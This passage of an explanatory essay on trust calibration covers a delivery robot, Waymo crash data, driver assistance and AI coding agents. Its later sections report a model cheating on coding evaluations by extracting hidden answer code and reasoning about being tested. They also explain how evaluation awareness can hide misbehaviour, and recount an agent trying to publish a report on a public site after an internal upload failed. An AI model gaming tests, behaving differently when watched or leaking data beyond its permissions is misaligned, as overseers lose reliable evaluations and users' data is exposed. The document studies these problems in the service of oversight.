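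Explanations of how a system reaches its decisions have had even more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations of individual decisions had no effect on calibration, while Yang and colleagues found that visual explanations helped. Wang and colleagues found that explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. Results were also mixed in the 2026 experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations raised appropriate reliance overall but did not help people spot incorrect advice.

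Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because a reliability figure describes performance directly, whereas an explanation describes a process, and users have to work out what it implies for performance. For example, an operator who knows that the robot's sensor can't see through vans can only use that knowledge if they also realise how often someone is behind one.

### Three messages about the robot

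Suppose the company can give its operators one of three messages:

- "97% safe";
- "99% with a clear view, 80% with a blocked view";
- a clip in which the robot fails at a blocked corner.

The original operator expects 90% of clear-view crossings and 88% of blocked ones to go well. The table assumes that she believes any figures she sees and that the clip lowers her expectation for blocked crossings to 78%, as one observed failure did under Zahedi and colleagues' framework. The costs are the same as for the cues.

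| Message | Expects (clear / blocked) | Supervises | Cost per crossing | Zone entries per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 88% | everything | 1.00 | 0 |
| "97% safe" | 97% / 97% | nothing | 0.58 | 29 |
| "99% / 80%" | 99% / 80% | blocked crossings | 0.28 | 9 |
| Clip | 90% / 78% | everything | 1.00 | 0 |

Telling the operator that the robot is "97% safe" can correct a general undertrust of it. The message reduces her error for clear views from 9 points to 2, but increases her error for blocked views from 8 points to 17. By her own costs she is better off than before, although 20 of the 29 zone entries happen at the blocked crossings she has stopped watching. The message also doesn't define "safe" or specify whether the 97% is per crossing or per shift.

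The two figures correct both errors, and they are the only message that leads her to the cheapest policy. But they don't explain the difference, so if the robot meets a hedge or thick fog, she has to guess whether that counts as a blocked view.

The clip can correct a mistaken belief about what the robot can see. An operator who realises that the robot can't detect hidden people can infer that it will also miss people behind hedges. But the clip doesn't correct her undertrust at clear junctions, so she still supervises everything. It would help much more with an operator who expects 97% everywhere and so supervises nothing. If the clip lowers her expectation for blocked crossings below 95%, she will start to supervise exactly the right ones.

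Viewers can't tell from a clip how often such failures happen, because the company would have clips to show whether the robot failed at one blocked crossing in five or one in 50. Suppose an operator estimates that the robot handles 88% of blocked crossings well, because she has watched 25 and 22 went well. If she counts each clip as another crossing, one clip lowers her estimate to 85%, five lower it to 73%, and all 20 from the log lower it to 49%. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give too much or too little weight to particular events. The company could caption one clip "This happens at about one in five crossings with a blocked view."

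None of the three messages would help Ben. He is wrong about whether the robot can start by itself, and the robot could fail at a blocked corner without stopping first.

### How much uncertainty to show

The 80% is an estimate, with a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. Showing the interval is more honest but gives the operator more to read while she is watching a junction. In Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, information about uncertainty often improved calibration, but in some studies it increased people's workload. People also took longer to adjust to alarms that showed a likelihood than to simple on/off warnings.

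A reasonable rule is to show the interval when it could change the user's decision. A user with a threshold of 95% doesn't need it here, because the whole interval is below the threshold for blocked views and above it for clear views (98.2% to 99.5%). For blocked views, "about 80%" is enough. For an operator whose costs put the threshold at 82%, the interval for blocked views includes values on both sides, so she should know that the evidence doesn't settle whether to supervise. The same is true of the new route, where 9 of 10 crossings went well and the interval is much wider.

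Words such as "good" and "fair" are quicker to read, but an operator can't compare them with a threshold. In Conlon and colleagues' scale, "good" covered a quarter of the range. Raw counts, such as "80 of 100 crossings" or "9 of 10 crossings", are a better compromise because they show both the success rate and how much evidence supports it, without statistical terms. A count doesn't show whether all 100 crossings took place beside the same parked van, or before the last software update, so the display should also give the place and dates.

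## Driverless cars and AI agents: measured behaviour and actual trust

People already use driverless cars and AI agents, and researchers have evidence on both how these systems behave and how much people trust them. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash counts with the corresponding miles, places and dates. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, and has published figures on how often people let it act. Other researchers have tested both kinds of system, and pollsters have asked people about driverless cars.

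### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with an estimate of the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes no matter who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
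|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates are harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, but about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It was published in a peer-reviewed journal when Waymo's total was 56.7 million miles.

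The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%), and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

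The two sources agree less well about individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer. The disagreement comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's data and 1.27 in the IIHS study. The IIHS study used the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes. The correction explains a factor of about 1.5, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably explains much of the rest. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 3% *higher* than human drivers', based on only two crashes.

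### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues say that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service safe. The benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than drivers of newer cars across 25.3 million miles, and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

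Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined crashes above a set severity from all companies that report to the US government. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. That seems a good answer for the overall result, though the exact size of the injury reduction remains uncertain.

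The average also hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by its benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. In most of these, someone else probably drove into the Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, and that 40% difference could be due to chance. A passenger judging how well the car handles intersections therefore needs a different figure from a driver following behind it.

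None of these rates covers freeways. Waymo offered freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities but paused them in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, as Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports. The company also says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the national rate. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but at least one crash was fatal. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car.

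### What people say about driverless cars

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. When asked about riding in a driverless car, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. Among the few who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable.

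A survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, found that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi (Scripps News, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*). That is more than three times Pew's 5%, perhaps because the surveys reached different mixes of people. Of the Cox respondents who had ridden in one, 83% said that riding had improved their view of autonomous vehicles (Marketplace, *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 2026).

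Riding in a driverless car does not necessarily make trust more accurate. People who are already comfortable with the idea are more likely to take a ride. A safe ride is also very weak evidence of the car's safety, because injuries are so rare. A five-mile ride has about one chance in 300,000 of involving an injury crash at Waymo's rate and one in 53,000 at the human benchmark rate. Riders can, however, judge whether the car brakes smoothly and whether it hesitates too much.

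Living near the cars doesn't guarantee trust either. Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars have driven 67 million miles. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most remained sceptical of the cars' safety. In a Texas poll by SAVE-US, a group campaigning for stricter rules, 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (FOX 7 Austin, *Poll*).

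### Why nobody can subtract one from the other

The public may undertrust driverless cars, but comparing 71% discomfort with 82% fewer injury crashes doesn't establish that.

Waymo's crash rate and Pew's survey cover different populations. The crash rate comes from five urban areas, while Pew's respondents live all over the United States, many of them in places where Waymo has never driven. The mismatch is greater for international surveys. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy, but an American crash rate cannot show whether that unease would be justified on British roads.

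They also describe different *scenarios*. Pew's question didn't name a company, city or type of road. A respondent who pictured an unfamiliar company's car on a snowy freeway might be right to feel uncomfortable, and Waymo's record couldn't show that they were wrong. According to SAVE-US, Tesla's Robotaxi service had at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles. That figure isn't limited to crashes with injuries, so it can't be compared with Waymo's rates, but it shows why someone might trust one company's cars and not another's.

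The *requirement* differs too. Waymo's figures count crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. People in Austin have complained about autonomous vehicles that stall or illegally pass school buses, and these failures don't appear in a crash rate unless someone is hit. In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes seems to meet that demand on surface streets, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted no injuries at all. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

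Even with all this settled, "comfortable" can't be compared directly with a number of crashes. The question used for the delivery robot, about the next 100 crossings, would not work here, because nearly everyone should answer that all of the next 100 rides will pass without an injury, whoever is driving. A better question would be, "Over a distance in which human drivers in your city have 100 injury crashes, how many would Waymo's cars have?" From Waymo's data, the answer is 18 overall, 10 in San Francisco and 35 in Los Angeles. From the IIHS rates, it is 19 overall. A Los Angeles resident who answered 90 would undertrust the cars by a wide margin, and one who answered 5 would overtrust them.

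### Overtrust in driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake, but the driver still has to watch the road. The evidence of overtrust is better for these systems. In 2018 a Tesla using its Autopilot system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he had relied too much on Autopilot.

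In a survey that IIHS published in 2022, 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of regular Autopilot users and 12% of regular users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require an attentive driver. Treating such a car as self-driving is overtrust whatever the system's success rate, because its maker never intended that use.

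The gap between 53% and 12% may be due as much to differences between the systems as to differences between their users. Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Good experiences with driverless taxis could increase overtrust if people generalise from a Waymo to their own car. Lee and See would call this a lack of functional specificity.

### Time horizons as a model of behaviour

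An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the agent over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then works out the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the agent runs.

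This is a simple learned behavioural model. Its usual form is a logistic curve,

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Length is the only input, so the model gives the same chance of success to any two tasks of equal length. The learned model that merged the robot's two sorts of junction had the same weakness.

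A 50% horizon is little help to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unchecked. If β is 1, the odds of success on a task of length t are h/t, where h is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so if h is 11.3 hours, the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 2.8 hours. The 95% horizon is 36 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 7 minutes. Horizons for higher success rates are also less certain, because they depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

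### One set of runs, three horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and the last column of the table shows what each would imply for an eight-hour task if β were 1.

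| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 59% |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 90% |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given | over 97% |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows; only the requirement changes. In the first row, the agent must complete the task within the rules, while in the last its result only has to pass the tests. The middle row excludes runs with cheating, which left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Uncertainty was large for earlier models too. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

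The first requirement is the most sensible for someone who wants working software, because a program that merely reproduces the expected test results is useless to her. But the 11.3-hour figure may be too low for her own work. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Her project may also contain no hidden answers to find, in which case the agent might do the work properly or fail. She would have to score the agent on tasks like her own to find out.

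### Systems that recognise a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Researchers call a system's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It matters because every estimate from test runs depends on those runs being a fair sample of how the system behaves in use.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Training may produce a similar difference between an AI agent's behaviour in tests and in normal use, even if nobody programs it in.

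Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 4% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of all tests. Evaluators will see the action in about 2% of test runs. If they see it in 200 of 10,000 runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.7% to 2.3%, which excludes the 4% rate in ordinary use. Running more tests would only narrow the interval around 2%. Tests can also make a system look worse than it is in use if they offer opportunities to cheat that ordinary work doesn't.

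METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Good results are therefore hard to interpret, and METR says that evaluators cannot settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's own independence was also limited, because OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of them.

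### Models learned from agents' runs

Engineers can also learn about an agent from its ordinary work, which avoids some of the difficulties with tests. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ProbGuard, which learns a discrete-time Markov chain from recorded runs. Such a chain is like an MDP without a choice of actions. ProbGuard then uses PAC bounds to issue warnings when the chance of reaching an unsafe state is too high.

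An incident at Anthropic suggests how such a monitor could help. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Suppose an upload failed in 100 of 1,000 recorded runs, and the agent turned to a public site in 5 of those 100 and in none of the others. At the start of a run, the estimated chance of a leak is 0.5%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. After an upload fails, the estimate rises to 5%, with an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. A monitor that warns when the upper end of the interval exceeds 2% would give no warning at the start of the run, but would warn after the failure, before the agent had published anything.

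As with the robot, someone has to choose states that capture the danger. A model that recorded only "the agent uses a tool" would not distinguish the internal drive from the public site. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) addresses this step for European data-protection law. Its main contribution is a way to turn an agent's run, including its ordinary-language text, into a sequence of labelled events that existing checking tools can process. The paper notes that the same agent can comply with the law in one conversation and break it in another with no change to its code, prompt or model.

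The calculation also has to allow for safeguards that fail together. Suppose two programs check outgoing documents for personal data, and each misses 5% of the documents containing it. If their mistakes are independent, both programs miss the same document 0.25% of the time. If the same things confuse both programs, that could rise to as much as 5%. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds, valid whatever the correlations are, on the chance that an agent breaks a rule. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard tests of agents.

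Like the robot's log, ordinary runs contain few examples of rare dangers, and they can go out of date when a new version of the language model replaces the old one.

### How often people let agents act

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission requests.

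The 97% measures reliance, but it doesn't show that anyone relies on the agent too much. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, an ideal reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The rejected plans are just as ambiguous, since a user may turn down a safe plan because she wants something else.

An experiment by Anthropic is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. They hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the code wasn't their own, so they may have cared less about damage than real users would.

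Approving a dangerous command is inappropriate reliance, but it isn't necessarily overtrust. A tester may have believed that the agent would do no harm, or may have stopped reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to "approval fatigue". The fall from 17% to 5% fits that explanation, but also fits growing trust after 50 harmless requests. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking testers, early and late in a session, how many of the agent's next 1,000 commands they expect to be dangerous. If their estimates stayed the same while refusals fell, fatigue would be the better explanation.

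Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently rather than less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This could be a sensible policy, like that of the operator who watches only the blocked crossings, but they may also interrupt more because they give the agent longer and harder tasks.

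In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a separate classifier decides which actions to block, so the company improves outcomes without correcting anyone's beliefs. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic was promoting its own product, but the difference between 89% and 13.6% is so large that the testers' lack of motivation probably doesn't explain all of it.

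Users now have to decide how far to trust the classifier, whose success rate also depends on the scenario. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After improvements, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had designed to defeat it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate in real use, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.
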